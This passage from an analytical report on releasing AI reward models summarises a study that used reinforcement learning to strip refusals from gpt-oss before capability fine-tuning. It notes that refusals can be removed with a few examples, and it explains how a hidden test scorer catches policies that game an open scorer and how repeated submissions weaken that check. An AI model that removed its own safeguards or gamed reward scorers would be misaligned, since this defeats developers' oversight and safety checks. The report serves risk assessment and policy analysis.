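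Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, illustrate what a well-resourced developer can do with its own rewards. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, they trained internal copies to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They imagined an attacker who had expert staff, specialised data and millions of dollars' worth of computing but could not build a comparable language model from scratch.

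The team first used reinforcement learning to reward answers that complied with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. The team then trained copies of the model on biology tasks with web browsing and on cybersecurity tasks with a computer terminal.

Training in biology raised scores substantially, partly because the model stopped refusing. The trained model still scored lower than OpenAI's closed model o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own tests, where it led by one point. On outside tests it performed about as well as o3 and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek R1, an open model. Training in cybersecurity brought little or no improvement, and no model could complete the simulated network attacks without hints. According to *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that neither version reached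 "High" capability, the level at which OpenAI considers a model to significantly increase existing risks of severe harm.

Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival open models, so they may have overstated how much gpt-oss added. Their capability results are also for models from mid-2025, so they are a poor guide to what newer models could do.

The source of the study's rewards is more relevant here. A developer can reward compliance by checking whether the model answered, and a program or another model can check the answers to many technical tasks. A public reward model that scores chat responses for helpfulness would have been of little use for either purpose. The study did not test whether such a reward model would help someone with much less money and skill. That person might gain more from it, but could also remove refusals by training a model on a few examples, or download a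 model from which someone else had removed them.

### Ways to release a scorer

Developers can choose levels of access between full release and secrecy. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats openness as a spectrum and points out that a developer can open a private model later but cannot close an open one. A developer who is unsure about a reward model can therefore start with limited access and widen it later. The table compares five options, and its entries are inferences from how people have audited and attacked reward models.

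| Option | What outsiders can examine | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Full weights | Scores, gradients and internal states | Almost nothing |
| Weights under a non-commercial licence | The same, for non-commercial work | Commercial use by companies that respect the licence |
| Gated download | The same, for approved users | Anonymous downloads, until someone shares a copy |
| Query access | Scores, within the owner's limits | Attacks that need gradients, and heavy use that the owner cannot see |
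| Open training scorer, hidden test scorer | Everything in the open scorer, but only scores from the hidden one | Unnoticed gaming by developers who submit their policies |

Licences are hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that people used Meta's open models for Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited this. A non-commercial licence probably deters mainly established companies, including some with good uses for the reward model.

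Gating is also hard to enforce. Kapoor and colleagues cite Meta's attempt to limit who could use its first LLaMA model in 2023 as an example. But a list of approved users would let a reward model's developer warn them about a newly discovered bias, which is difficult when downloads are anonymous.

If users can only query a reward model, its owner can monitor use and cut off suspicious accounts. But the owner can't tell audits from training by query volume alone. Rufus-Air's last training stage used about 111,000 judgements up to the released version, while an audit that scores every token in Llama 3's vocabulary as an answer to a single question takes about 128,000. The owner would also have to consider who was asking and what they submitted. It could change or withdraw the model, which would make published results hard to repeat. The UK AI Security Institute recommends full-access audits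 before a model's weights become public, because tests of inputs and outputs cannot measure what someone could do by modifying the model.

A hidden test scorer can help detect reward hacking. A developer trains a policy against the open scorer, then submits the policy's answers to the hidden scorer's operator. If the open score has risen but the hidden score has not, the policy has probably gamed the open scorer. This works only if the two scorers make different mistakes.

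Repeated submissions also weaken the test. Suppose a developer submits 16 equally good versions of a policy, and the hidden scorer's result for each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one point. The highest-scoring version will, on average, score about 1.8 points too high. The operator could limit submissions or replace the hidden scorer periodically, but neither step would stop deliberate misuse, because someone misusing a reward model has no reason to submit anything.

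### Whether EU rules reach reward models

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets these duties, though only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. How they apply to reward models, as described below, is an inference from the guidelines' general criteria.

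The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ computing operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter per training token. By that estimate, a model with 8 billion parameters passes the threshold after about 2.1 trillion tokens, and many modern base models are trained on more than that.

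A scalar reward model would usually fail the other half of the test, because it outputs a number rather than text. Its task is also narrow, and the guidelines exclude models limited to narrow tasks, such as playing chess or transcribing speech. However, Lambert and colleagues note that some reward models keep the ability to generate text, so the boundary is not perfectly clear.

A generative reward model writes language and often starts from a large general-purpose model, so it is more likely to qualify. Its maker may still have no new duties, because someone who modifies another company's model normally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original compute is unknown and the model is not among the most advanced, the limit is a third of 10²³ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²².

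Few reward models are likely to reach that limit. If Skywork trained an 8-billion-parameter scorer once on its 26 million pairs, with 1,000 tokens for each prompt and answer, the training would take about 2.5 × 10²¹ operations, less than a tenth of the limit. NVIDIA's 235-billion-parameter scorer, built from an Alibaba model, would probably fall below its own limit too.

The scorer for Nemotron 3 Ultra differs because NVIDIA started from an early version of its own language model. The Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pretraining run as one model. NVIDIA's duties for Ultra would therefore probably extend to this scorer, even though an outside company could build a similar one from Ultra without becoming a provider.

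Where the duties apply, the Act exempts providers of open-source models from some of them, unless the model is advanced enough to pose "systemic risk". A non-commercial licence, like those of Beaver's cost model and Chai's first scorers, would rule out the exemption, but a gated download would not if the checks were reasonable and did not discriminate unfairly. Exempt providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. They do not have to prepare the technical documentation, which covers testing and evaluation results and would be the most likely place to find out what a scorer rewards.
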